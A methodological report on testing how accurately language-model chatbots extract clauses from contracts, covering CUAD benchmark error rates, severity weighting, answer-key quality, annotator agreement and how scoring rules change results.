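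Separating target mismatches from other gaps reversed the ranking of two models. When all gaps were counted, an automated detector found at least one in 96.3% of GPT-4o's paragraphs and 95.5% of those by Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model. Without target mismatches, the figures were 79.5% for GPT-4o and 82.1% for Llama-3-8B. These differences are small enough to be chance, since the researchers sampled only 500 paragraphs per model and tested the detector on just 20. The distinction still matters for contracts, where an answer may add a true detail that the answer key leaves out.

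### Which clauses go wrong most often

The largest comparison of error types in contract extraction is the first experiment by Yadav and Gurugubelli. They tested GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model read all 510 CUAD contracts in full three times and looked for all 41 headings. The models gave 249,252 answers in total. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded the correctly detected clauses against the CUAD labels.

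The researchers sorted the headings into four groups. Five are numeric, such as liability caps and minimum purchases. Six are temporal, such as expiry dates and renewal terms. Three are factual: the document's name, the parties and the governing law. The other 27 are obligations and entitlements, including audit rights, licences and termination for convenience.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
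|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent clauses reported as present | 11.8% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Present clauses missed | 11.6% | 4.5% | 10.8% | 18.0% |
| Content errors in clauses found, all groups | 51.8% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 56.5% |
| Numeric | 70.3% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 74.3% |
| Obligations and entitlements | 64.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 73.6% |
| Factual | 44.3% | 36.0% | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| Temporal | 29.7% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 35.1% |

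For every model, the grader found content errors in 65–74% of numeric and obligation clauses but only 29–35% of temporal ones. The overall rates don't show this gap of about 40 points. Repeating the test barely changed the results. The comparison between obligation and temporal clauses is the most reliable, because the numeric and factual groups contain few headings. Averaged over the four models, error rates for obligations range from 43% for termination for convenience to 89% for services after termination.

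This is partly because an obligation has more parts to get wrong. For numeric clauses, Yadav and Gurugubelli also suggest that models replace the contract's values with typical ones from their training data, such as a five-million-dollar cap. Their evidence is that errors persisted even though the prompt contained detailed notes on numeric clauses. But those notes explain which clauses belong under each heading, for example that an exclusion of certain kinds of damages is not a cap, so they would not stop a model from misquoting an amount. A liability cap is also often a long sentence with exceptions, so "numeric" errors need not involve a number. Section 8.2 of the invented agreement, for example, contains no dollar figure, and its carve-out is the easiest part to miss.

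Content rates cover only the clauses that a model found. To see how many of the clauses in the contracts it both found and stated correctly, multiply the share found by the share of those that matched the key. For GPT-5.2:

$$(1 - 0.116) \times (1 - 0.518) = 0.884 \times 0.482 = 0.426$$

By the grader's standard, GPT-5.2 therefore got about 43% of the clauses fully right. Gemini 3 Flash got 47% and Llama 36%, although Llama agreed with the answer key most often on whether a clause was present. Llama missed more than half of the numeric clauses and got only 12% of them fully right.

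### What "52% hallucination" means

Yadav and Gurugubelli call the content-error rate of about 52% a hallucination rate, which a reader could easily take to mean that the models invented half of what they reported. The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning, even among companies that sell legal software. Magesh and colleagues describe one Thomson Reuters executive who seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, and another who applied it to any plausible answer that is completely false.

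Counting the answers makes the 52% easier to interpret. The published rates imply that about 32% of the questions concerned a clause that was present. For every 1,000 questions, GPT-5.2's results then come out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Clause present, answer matches the key | 136 |
| Clause present, answer differs from the key | 147 |
| Clause present, GPT-5.2 missed it | 37 |
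| Clause absent, GPT-5.2 reported one | 80 |
| Clause absent, GPT-5.2 reported none | 600 |

The 52% is 147 errors among the 283 clauses that GPT-5.2 correctly detected. GPT-5.2 also reported 80 clauses that were not in the contracts, which brings the total to 227 errors among 363 reported clauses, or 62.5%. Across all 1,000 questions, 264 answers were wrong, or 26%. Because these rates use different totals, a quoted error rate is unclear unless its total is given.

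A bigger uncertainty is whether the 147 answers were really wrong, because the grader did not have the contract. It compared each answer only with the CUAD label and failed the answer if either one lacked a condition found in the other.

CUAD's labels often leave out part of a clause on purpose. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CUAD*, annotators replaced the parts of a sentence that didn't belong under the heading with a marker. In the card's example, a clause allows termination in cases (a), (b) and (c), but only (c) counts as termination for convenience, so the label keeps the opening words and (c). But Yadav and Gurugubelli told the models to return every span that carries the clause's operative meaning, including exceptions, conditions and cross-references. A model that followed this instruction and quoted the whole sentence would include (a) and (b), and the grader could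 mark them as extra conditions. The study defines an extra condition as one absent from the source, but the grader couldn't check whether a condition was absent.

The same thing could happen with the invented agreement if its carve-out for confidentiality were in a separate sentence, Section 8.3. Annotators might mark that sentence under "Uncapped Liability" and leave it out of the label for "Cap on Liability". A chatbot that quoted both sentences when asked about the cap would give Customer the more useful answer but might still be marked wrong.

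Nobody knows how much of the 52% comes from mismatches of this kind. Most of the errors fell into the grader's broad "scope" category, which could include both real misreadings and quotations that just start or end in a different place from the label. The grader failed at least 29% of answers even for dates and durations, which are usually short and easy to compare, and this may also point to a problem with the labels or the grading. No human checked the grader's verdicts. A lawyer could reduce the uncertainty by checking a random sample of failed answers against the contracts. If 40% of the failed answers were acceptable, GPT-5.2's error rate would fall from 52% to 31%, assuming that the answers the grader passed were all correct.

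The gap between obligations and dates may shrink on such a check too, because an answer and a label can differ in more ways when the clause is longer. But the gap is unlikely to vanish. Haque and Singh read ChatGPT's answers closely and found cases where it dropped conditions or turned options into duties, and dates offer fewer chances for either mistake.

### Whether a chatbot adds or leaves out

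Two chatbots with equal error rates can fail in opposite ways. To measure this, Yadav and Gurugubelli devised the Risk Direction Index, which uses two of the grader's labels: an extra condition, where the answer contains one that the key lacks, and a missing condition, where the key contains one that the answer lacks. The index is

$$\text{RDI} = \frac{p_{\text{extra}} - p_{\text{missing}}}{100}$$

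where each *p* is the percentage of a model's content errors with that label. A positive index means that the model adds more conditions than it drops, and a negative one means the reverse.

Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.2 have almost the same content-error rate, 52.1% and 51.8%, but their errors lean in opposite directions. For GPT-5.2, 21.0% of the errors were extra conditions and about 4.9% were missing ones. Subtracting the missing share from the extra share gives an index of +0.161. For Qwen3-32B, about 3.5% were extra conditions and 23.7% were missing ones, so its index is −0.202. The 95% confidence intervals, each about 0.02 wide, are far apart. Llama's index is −0.190 and Gemini 3 Flash's is −0.024.

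The index describes only the mix of errors, so it helps to convert it back into a share of clauses. By the grader's verdicts, Qwen3-32B dropped a condition from about 12% of the clauses it found, and GPT-5.2 from about 2.5%. The overall rates don't show this difference, which is large for someone worried about missing a deadline or an exception.

The "missing" half of the index is more reliable than the "extra" half. If a label contains a condition, CUAD's annotators found it in the contract and thought it relevant, so an answer without it usually leaves out something relevant. An extra condition may be invented, or it may be genuine contract text that the annotators left out of the label. GPT-5.2's positive index could therefore mean that it invents conditions or that it quotes more of the contract. Searching the contracts for the added words would help show which. The confidence intervals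 reflect only how much the index would vary with a different sample of answers, so they don't help distinguish between the two explanations.

Yadav and Gurugubelli recommend a positive index where a missed duty creates liability, because reviewers can spot and reject additions. This assumes that reviewers compare the answer with the contract. Their own example of a dangerous error is an invented liability cap that gets through review and misleads people for months.

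They also describe a model with a negative index as one that "understates". Such a model does leave out text, but its answers can still overstate the parties' rights and duties, because removing an exception makes a rule broader. Without its carve-out, Section 8.2 gives Supplier more protection than the parties agreed. Without the words "after the first anniversary", Section 9.1 gives Customer a right to leave that it doesn't yet have. Reviewers should therefore record which party's position the answer overstates, as well as whether words are missing or added.

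The index covers only conditions within clauses that a model found. A model's errors on clauses can differ in direction from its errors on conditions. Gemini 3 Flash reports many clauses that aren't in the answer key and misses few that are, but it adds and omits conditions about equally. Qwen3-32B also adds more clauses than it misses, but its errors on conditions are mostly omissions.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

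Errors of the same type and direction can differ in seriousness. If a chatbot reports a ninety-day notice period for termination for convenience as sixty days, the customer may have to pay for another month. The same mistake about the notice needed to stop an automatic renewal could bind the customer to the contract for another year.

Some evidence suggests that a model's error rate is a poor guide to how serious its errors are. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored answers by 21 open models to 10,000 questions in eight domains on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Models with matching accuracy differed substantially in how their errors were spread across the scale, and error rates left about 65% of the variation between models unexplained. The benchmark doesn't test contract extraction.

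For contracts, a reviewer can rate each error by asking what would happen if the person using the answer acted on it without checking. Four levels are enough for most purposes:

| Level | Consequence of relying on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody would act differently | The answer misspells a party's name in an internal list |
| 2 | Wasted work or a trivial cost | Customer sends a notice to stop a renewal that the contract doesn't provide for |
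| 3 | A limited loss | Customer gives sixty days' notice instead of ninety and pays for another month |
| 4 | Loss of an important right, or a large liability | Customer settles a claim over leaked trade secrets for a year's fees because the answer left out the carve-out |

How serious an error is depends on who is asking. If Supplier relied on the answer that left out the carve-out, it might buy too little insurance, which is also serious but calls for different action. Someone who knows the business should set the seriousness levels, preferably before seeing which chatbot made which mistakes.

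An answer with several errors should be rated by its most serious one. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) applies this rule, which it calls the Max Severity Principle, to contract clauses drafted by chatbots. Each clause is scored from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (void, illegal or likely to end in litigation) on nine qualities such as clarity and legal soundness. Averaging the scores would make a clause with one 5 and eight 1s look nearly perfect, at 1.4, despite a decisive legal defect. One defect the paper describes is a liability cap without exceptions for confidentiality, fraud and infringement of intellectual property. Leaving out those exceptions is a fault in drafting whenever the deal needs them, but in extraction it is an error only if the contract contains them.

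It is better to report how many errors in a batch fall at each level of seriousness than to report only the worst one, since almost any large batch will contain a serious error. If reviewers need a single number, they can give each level a weight and add up the results. Demir and Canbaz proposed a measure of this general kind for court citations, the Average Severity Error, because plain accuracy did not reflect the practical impact of a mistake.

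Weighting errors can change which chatbot looks better, as the detection results for Gemini 3 Flash and Llama show. The counts below are again per 1,000 questions, calculated from Yadav and Gurugubelli's published rates. The last column assumes that reporting an absent clause is usually a level 2 error (weight 1) and missing a clause is usually a level 3 error (weight 5).

| Model | Absent clauses reported | Present clauses missed | Total errors | Weighted total |
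|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 58 | 110 | 342 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 130 | 14 | 144 | 200 |

Llama makes fewer detection errors, but Gemini has the lower weighted total, and this holds whenever a missed clause is treated as more than about 1.8 times as serious as a falsely reported one. Content errors would add little difference between the two models, since Llama has about 148 and Gemini about 156.

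For some fields the weights should be reversed. *Better Call CLAUSE* also lists a dispute over a construction contract that it describes as lacking a clear limitation of liability. If a chatbot fabricated a cap for such a contract, the builder would believe it was protected from a claim that could far exceed its fee. A false report could then be a level 4 error, and Llama's caution would be an advantage. The right weights therefore depend on the field and the user, and anyone who publishes a weighted score should also publish the unweighted counts so that others can apply their own weights.

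## Choosing the contracts and making an answer key

Error counts depend on which contracts the reviewers chose and which answers they counted as correct. A team testing a chatbot has to settle both in advance, along with exactly how the chatbot will receive the contracts.

### Which contracts to use

The random sample should resemble the contracts that someone plans to have reviewed. If those include short leases, long supply agreements and crooked scans of signed copies, the sample should include them in roughly the same proportions. A contract and its amendments should go in together, because a lawyer would read them all. The sample should include redacted contracts if the full collection does, since Haque and Singh noticed more errors in redacted clauses.

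A good score on one collection may not carry over to another. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tested the extraction software of Box, a document-storage company, on CUAD and on a private collection of leases. With the model Gemini 1.5 Flash, the software reached an F1 of 0.82 on CUAD and 0.43 on the leases. The kind of contract is one possible reason for the gap. Others are that the lease test asked for more than 40 fields at once, compared with eight in the CUAD test, and that the researchers had trained part of the software on CUAD contracts.

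The sample also needs enough contracts with the clause and enough without it. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, counted both for the 102 contracts in CUAD's standard test set. Only nine of the 41 headings had at least 30 contracts of each kind. Every contract has a title and parties, so those two headings can't be used to test whether a model makes up terms that a contract lacks. Only one contract provides for source code escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a program's code for safekeeping. The cut-off of 30 is a matter of choice, and lowering it to 20 would admit 18 headings. The section on human checking deals with how many contracts are enough. When a random draw contains too few contracts of one kind, the team can add a separate batch of that kind.

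Some researchers choose contracts because they contain many of the terms to be extracted, which leaves few chances to catch a model inventing one. In *A Few Good Clauses*, Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared a model made by their employer, the legal software company Onit, with five general models on 24 contracts from EDGAR. They chose the contracts from a pool where a preliminary extraction had found at least 22 of the 26 fields in each. The answer key has 508 entries out of a possible 624 (24 × 26), so fewer than a fifth of the questions had nothing to find, compared with 70% in CUAD's test set. The pool may also have excluded contracts whose fields are hard to find.

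### Whether the model has seen the contracts before

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. If a test contract was in that text, the model may partly remember its terms, and that memory wouldn't help with a private contract. CUAD carries this risk because its contracts are public on EDGAR and the dataset, including its labels, is free to download, as The Atticus Project's *Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD) (Commercial Contracts) Labeling Handbook* (2021) confirms. Collecting EDGAR's contents in bulk is also routine. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (2025) gathered over a million contracts from it, and *BeanCounter* (2024) turned EDGAR's public filings into a dataset for training language models.

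The evidence that such exposure raises scores on CUAD is indirect. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on about eight gigabytes of unlabelled EDGAR contracts before training it on the CUAD task. This raised its score only slightly, from 42.6 to 45.2 on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall. But a modern chatbot is far larger than RoBERTa, and its training data may include the labels as well as the contracts. Outsiders can rarely check this. Tekin used a public model whose makers say they trained it on CUAD, but still could not establish which contracts were in the training data.

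Researchers have tested for exposure more directly with other legal material. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) describes a test in which a model has to pick out the original wording of tax-law problems from several options. The test allows for the model's tendency to favour certain positions in the list. A model that still picks the original too often has probably been exposed to it before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that accuracy on law questions from a well-known exam-style benchmark fell by 19.8 percentage points when the questions referred to their subject indirectly. Either method would work on CUAD's clauses.

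A model can also guess a term correctly without reading the clause or having seen the contract before. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked people and models to predict it from the rest. The models were right 88% of the time and experienced lawyers 59%. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. So a test made up of standard terms can't show whether a model read the clause or guessed.

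Private contracts with some unusual terms deal with both problems. If only public contracts are available, the team can alter copies, for example by changing a notice period from ninety days to eighty-five everywhere it appears. If a chatbot still answers "ninety", it is not relying on the text it was given.

### Fixing the set-up

The same model can do well or badly on the same contracts depending on how they are given to it. An early demonstration was *The RAG Report*, a 2024 study from the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Raini, Kennedy and colleagues used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In this method, software splits each contract into passages, searches for those likely to contain the relevant clause and gives the model only those. By adjusting the search and the prompts, they raised average accuracy from 74% to 95% without changing or retraining the models.

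Their final version split contracts into overlapping passages of 3,500 characters. It searched these by keyword and by similarity of meaning, then gave GPT-4 the ten best passages in their original order. Each type of clause had its own prompt. They used a follow-up prompt to direct the model to particular points and, where necessary, to claim that it had missed something.

Passage length mattered less than it first seemed to. In a test on the 100 longest CUAD contracts, the top-ranked passage contained the right clause 37% of the time with passages of 3,500 characters and 28% with passages of 2,500. But a longer passage is more likely to contain the clause because it holds more text. When the researchers retrieved equal amounts of text, the figures were 65.2% with the longer passages and 64.6% with the shorter ones.

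The 95% figure comes from versions of GPT-4 that are long outdated, and it may have been somewhat too high even for them. Raini and colleagues chose the passage length using 100 CUAD contracts, then tested the search on all 510, including those 100. They mention similar results on the firm's own documents but publish figures only for CUAD. The true size of the gain is uncertain, but GPT-4's accuracy on contracts clearly depended on the set-up, so an accuracy figure meant little without a description of it.

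Han and Jalagam's comparisons are more recent, though newer models have replaced the ones they tested too. Within each row of the table, the model and the contracts stay the same.

| Change in set-up | Contracts | Model | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 tokens of well-chosen passages instead of 64,000 tokens | CUAD | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| A trained ranking of passages instead of a plain similarity search | CUAD | Text-Unicorn | 0.66 | 0.76 |
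| Answers in a fixed data format | Leases | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Answers in a fixed data format | Leases | GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Answers in a fixed data format | Leases | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Claude did best of the three on leases with the fixed format, but GPT-4o was slightly ahead without it. The models also extracted more fields when some programs converted the PDF files to text than when others did. Han and Jalagam counted the extracted fields in that comparison, which doesn't show how many were right.

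When every model gets the whole contract, the comparison doesn't depend on a separate search for the relevant passages. Lincoln and colleagues did this in 2026, giving each model the same prompt and requesting all 26 fields at once. An identical set-up can still favour one model. Onit had trained its own model on nearly 90,000 examples in the output format that the test required, while the general models got only written instructions. Onit's model had the highest F1, 0.84, against 0.82 for the best general model, and familiarity with the format could explain a gap that small.

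Before the first scored run, the team should record the exact model version, its settings, the full prompt, the conversion program, the number of fields per request, and whether the model gets whole contracts or passages. It should develop the prompt on other contracts and keep the set-up unchanged once scoring starts. Han and Jalagam saw answers vary between runs even at temperature 0, so it is worth running the whole test several times and reporting the spread. Companies update their chatbots, sometimes without much notice, so a score applies only to the version tested.

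### Defining each field

A field name alone is too ambiguous. CUAD's "Cap on Liability", for instance, also covers time limits on bringing claims. If a contract sets a one-year deadline for claims but no maximum amount, CUAD's answer is "yes", while a chatbot given only the field name could reasonably answer "no". Either reading is acceptable, but the prompt must give the chatbot the same definition that the lawyers use to write the answer key.

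A team with five or ten fields doesn't need a rulebook as long as CUAD's and can usually manage with a paragraph for each. For the notice period in the invented agreement between Supplier and Customer, it might read:

> State how many days' notice a party must give to end the contract without cause. Apply all amendments. If the parties' periods differ, give each with the party's name. Ignore notice to stop a renewal and notice after a breach. If the number is blacked out, answer "redacted". If no party has this right, answer "none". Quote every passage the answer depends on.

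CUAD shows why the rule about redactions is useful. Its key records a partly blank date as "1/[]/2020", and *LexGLUE* reports entries for the parties that consist only of a blank line. A chatbot that says the name has been blacked out is right, but its answer would match neither the blank nor a real name. Trying the definitions on a few spare contracts reveals such cases before they affect the scores.

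### Labelling and agreement

Two lawyers should answer every question for every contract, without seeing each other's answers or the chatbot's. A senior lawyer should settle any differences, as in the study by Lincoln and colleagues, where at least two lawyers reviewed each contract. The senior lawyer should write down the reason for each decision. If the reason amounts to a new rule, it goes into the definition, and the lawyers recheck the contracts they already reviewed.

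Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that labeling contracts for CUAD takes five to ten minutes a page. At that rate, two lawyers who each label the same 50 contracts of 18 pages need 150 to 300 hours in total. The estimate covers 41 fields, so labeling fewer should go faster.

Before the senior lawyer steps in, the team should measure how often the first two agreed. If they often disagree about a field, no chatbot can be expected to match the key on it, and the definition probably needs work. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of contracts for which both gave the same answer, but it can mislead. Suppose the lawyers look for source code escrow in 100 contracts:

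| | Lawyer B: yes | Lawyer B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer A: yes** | 2 | 4 |
| **Lawyer A: no** | 4 | 90 |

The two readers agree on 92 of the 100 contracts, but neither saw an escrow clause in 90 of them. At least one reader saw a clause in the other ten contracts, and they agree on only two of those.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the lawyers did than chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

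Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each lawyer said "yes" just as often but at random. Each lawyer said "yes" 6% of the time, so $p_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 = 0.887$, and kappa is $(0.92 - 0.887) / (1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.29. If the clause were common, with 46 contracts in each of the two agreeing cells and four in each of the other two, raw agreement would still be 92%, but $p_e$ would fall to 0.50 and kappa would be 0.84. On a widely used scale that *LAMUS* (2026) reprints, 0.29 is "fair" and 0.84 is "almost perfect".

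Kappa also has a weakness: when nearly all answers are alike, a few disagreements can lower it sharply. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls it unstable under these conditions and uninformative by itself. For this reason, *LP-Eval* (2026) used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. AC1 for the escrow table is 0.91, which looks excellent, although kappa for the same answers looks poor. A team can avoid arguing over which measure to use by publishing the four counts. It can also treat one lawyer's answers as the key and score the other's against them. Here that gives an F1 of 0.33, which is low enough to show that the definition of escrow needs work before anyone scores a chatbot on it.

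Readers can also use published counts to check reported agreement scores. In *Generating Clarification Questions for Disambiguating Contracts* (2024), two annotators marked each of 1,000 CUAD sentences as ambiguous or not, and a third decided the 120 on which they differed. The paper reports a kappa of 0.61. But the first two annotators agreed on 88% of the sentences, and the final labels were split almost evenly, 524 to 476, which implies a kappa of about 0.76. The paper describes its figure as an average, so the gap might come from averaging over batches of sentences.

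### How good CUAD's labels are

CUAD had more checking than most teams could manage. Besides the students' training and the lawyers' review, Hendrycks and colleagues had three more annotators verify each label. But the checks were done in sequence, so later reviewers worked from existing labels. A reviewer who sees a highlighted clause can easily judge whether it belongs there, but has less reason to look for one that nobody highlighted. The keyword and eBrevia searches partly made up for this, and the team repeated the eBrevia step until almost all the new suggestions were wrong. An oddly worded clause that the students and both searches missed would still be missing from the key.

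Haque and Singh found such gaps when they checked some of the contracts by hand. They report that the labels for termination for convenience and for services after termination often left out relevant passages, but they don't say how many contracts they checked or how many passages were missing. A chatbot may lose marks for finding one of these passages. Gaps in the key may account for part of the 89% content-error rate that Yadav and Gurugubelli found for services after termination, though they describe CUAD as "a complete ground-truth oracle".

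Other defects affect the form of the labels. *LexGLUE* notes that the entries for the parties include company names, whole sentences and roles such as "Franchisee". A program that compares words can't match "Franchisee" to the franchisee's company name, though a person can see that both mean the same party. *MExAS* merged 2,057 clauses with identical text and found 36 more that overlapped because annotators had marked the same text more than once. Repeated text isn't necessarily an error, since companies reuse wording, but it gives some passages extra weight in a score.

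Han and Jalagam found and corrected label errors while reading their models' step-by-step reasoning, but again gave no number. CUAD has no overall error rate, so nobody can adjust a published score for mistakes in the answer key. Anyone who uses CUAD for a test should have a lawyer recheck the labels for the fields and contracts they use. For the two termination headings, the lawyer needs to reread the whole contract.

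### Correcting the key when the chatbot is right

Any answer key will contain mistakes, and a good chatbot's answers will reveal some of them. Reviewing the answers marked wrong and fixing the key wherever the chatbot was right biases the result if it is done for only one chatbot.

Suppose two chatbots each match the key on 170 of 200 yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 12. Chatbot A is right on six of the 12, and chatbot B is right on the other six. If the team reviews only A's apparent errors, it corrects only the six entries that A got right. A's score rises to 176, and B's drops to 164 because B gave the same wrong answers as the key on those six. A now seems clearly better, 88% to 82%. Correcting all 12 entries would put both back at 170.

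A fair review covers every system's disagreements with the answer key. The reviewing lawyer should see the contract along with the competing answers, which should be in random order with nothing to show which came from the key. The lawyer should also check a random sample of questions where every chatbot matched the key, because an error shared by the key and all the chatbots never appears as a disagreement. This check matters even more when only one chatbot is being tested. Reviewing only its apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it, because wrong answers that match errors in the key still count as correct.

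Agreement among several models can't replace the lawyer, because the models may share the same errors. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines this problem in loan conditions described in companies' annual reports. Automatic correction has a poor record too. *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) compared two corrected versions of a popular dataset of labelled names. The version corrected mostly by algorithms had many wrong corrections and still contained many real errors, while thorough checking by people had fixed nearly all of them. Software is still useful for flagging entries to recheck.

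After correcting the key, the team should rescore every chatbot and publish the old scores beside the new ones, as Tekin did after finding a mistake in the program that compared answers with CUAD's labels. If a correction follows from a new rule, such as counting deadlines for claims as caps, the lawyers must apply the rule to every contract in the test, including those where it makes a chatbot's answer wrong.

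## Scoring answers against the answer key

Once the answer key is settled, the team needs a rule for deciding when an answer matches it. This is easy for a yes-or-no field but harder for a quotation, because the chatbot may return slightly more or less text than the lawyers marked, or the right passage with one word changed. The same answer can count as correct under one reasonable matching rule and wrong under another.

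### One clause under four rules

Take the invented agreement again, leaving its amendment aside. The field is termination for convenience, and the key holds the whole of Section 9.1. The chatbot returns this much of it:

> Customer may terminate this Agreement for convenience on sixty (60) days' written notice

The missing words are "after the first anniversary of the Effective Date". Anyone relying on the answer would think that Customer could give notice in the first month.

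The answer passes under the any-overlap rule because it shares some text with the key. It fails under full coverage, which requires the answer to contain everything the lawyers marked. It also fails under strict equivalence, which compares meaning and requires the parties, numbers, dates, conditions and exceptions to be the same, with nothing missing or added.

Jaccard similarity gives a score between 0 and 1. It divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together:

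$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Section 9.1 has 21 words, 20 of them distinct because "the" occurs twice. The chatbot returned 13 of these and added no others, so the similarity is 13/20, or 0.65. According to Tekin, CUAD's official scoring program uses a cut-off of 0.5 to decide whether an answer passes, so this one would pass.

The table applies the same rules to three more answers.

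| Answer | Any overlap | Full coverage | Jaccard | Strict equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 9.1 up to "written notice" | Pass | Fail | 0.65 | Fail |
| All of Section 9.1, with "shall" in place of "may" | Pass | Fail | 0.90 | Fail |
| All of Section 9.1, followed by all of Section 8.2 | Pass | Pass | 0.53 | Fail |
| "Once a year has passed since the Effective Date, Customer may end this Agreement without cause on 60 days' written notice." | Fail | Fail | 0.37 | Pass |

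With a cut-off of 0.5, Jaccard similarity passes the three faulty answers and fails the only one that states the right correctly. CUAD's program is designed for quotations, so it unsurprisingly can't handle a restatement. The second row is more worrying, because changing an option into a duty alters only one word out of 20, and the answer gets the highest score in the column. Jaccard similarity treats all words alike, so a wrong "shall" lowers the score no more than a wrong "this".

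Some papers report a token F1, which applies precision and recall to words instead of clauses. All 13 words in the first answer are in the key, so its precision is 1. The key has 21 words, so the answer's recall is 13/21, or 0.62, and its token F1 is 0.76. A reader who sees only "F1" in a results table can't tell whether the score is for words or clauses.

Approximate character matching has a similar weakness. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a project at the German central bank, counted a value as correct if it was more than 80% similar to one a person had marked. This cut-off allows for scanning errors and changes in word order. But "60 days' written notice" and "90 days' written notice" differ in only one character out of 23, so a contract team using the same cut-off would accept the wrong period.

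The same project rejected scoring by position, which requires the quotation to come from the place the annotators marked. Long documents repeat information, and the annotators had not tried to mark every occurrence. Contracts repeat information too, so if a schedule at the back also states the notice period and the key marks only Section 9.1, scoring by position would mark a chatbot wrong for correctly quoting the schedule.

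Small tests on real answers show how much the scoring rule can change a model's score. In April 2026, Nomos, a software project, asked each of three models 40 CUAD questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 47% of the time when its answer had to match the key exactly, and 72% when it only had to contain the key's answer. GPT-4o scored 45% and 75%. With 40 questions, the small differences between the models mean little, but Claude's 25-point gap comes from scoring the same answers under both rules.

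The same scoring rule can give different results when different people program it. Tekin's first scoring program treated repeated spaces differently from CUAD's. It also lacked CUAD's special rule for the "Parties" heading, which accepts any answer that contains the labelled name. Correcting both differences raised recall from 77.7% to 82.0% on the same output.

### ContractEval and full coverage

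ContractEval, by Liu and colleagues, covers all 41 headings for each of the 102 contracts in CUAD's test set. It lists 19 models, but only 14 are distinct, because five were tested in two modes. The paper reports 4,128 questions, but 41 times 102 is 4,182, which is also Tekin's count from the test file, so the paper probably swapped two digits. According to Tekin, 1,244 of the questions have a clause to find and 2,938 don't.

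GPT-4.1 reached an F1 of 0.641, just behind the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at 0.644. Both models date from 2025 and have since been replaced several times over. Liu and colleagues also report F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

$$F_2 = \frac{5 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{4 \cdot \text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

They don't report precision and recall, but readers can calculate both from F1 and F2 if the two scores pool all the questions. For GPT-4.1, this gives a precision of about 0.60 and a recall of about 0.69. The last three columns below follow from these values and the numbers of present and absent clauses. The bottom two rows show hypothetical programs that don't read the contract.

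| | F1 | F2 | Jaccard | Present clauses fully quoted | Absent clauses reported | Right outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.644 | 0.678 | 0.435 | 70% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.641 | 0.672 | 0.472 | 69% | 20% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.523 | 0.578 | 0.458 | 62% | 32% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 0.497 | 0.604 | 0.506 | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Always answers "no related clause" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
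| Always returns the whole contract | 0.459 | 0.679 | near 0 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

A program that never finds anything has higher accuracy (the share of right outcomes in the last column) than both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 beats it by only seven points. So an accuracy figure for contract extraction should always come with the score of a program that gives the same answer every time. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), a test of open models on legal documents, compares every model with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, and all the models beat it.

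Full coverage has the opposite weakness, since an answer never loses marks for being too long. A program that returned the entire contract every time would score 0.679 on F2, slightly above every model in the study. Liu and colleagues guard against this by also reporting Jaccard similarity, on which such a program would score very poorly. But they average it only over questions where the contract contains the clause, so a model's score doesn't fall when it reports clauses that aren't there. This is how Gemini 2.5 Pro can rank last of the four commercial models by F1 but first by Jaccard similarity.

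GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" for 7.1% of the questions that had a clause, or about one in 14. The paper gives this rate as a proportion of "test cases", which must mean questions with a clause, because one compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B has a rate of 30.6% and only 29.7% of all the questions have a clause. In roughly another 24% of cases, GPT-4.1 returned some text but not all of the labelled span. Full coverage gives all of these answers the same mark, although some lacked a harmless opening phrase, some lacked a condition, and some were the wrong clause.

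A model can get a low rate of wrong "no related clause" answers by hardly ever giving that answer. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had a rate of zero, which Liu and colleagues call impressive. But its F1 and F2 imply that it fully quoted only about 31% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause for about 84% of those that were absent. A model can likewise avoid false reports by never reporting a clause. The old model that Tekin tested returned nothing for source code escrow, so it had no false reports in 101 contracts without such a clause, but it missed the one contract that had one.

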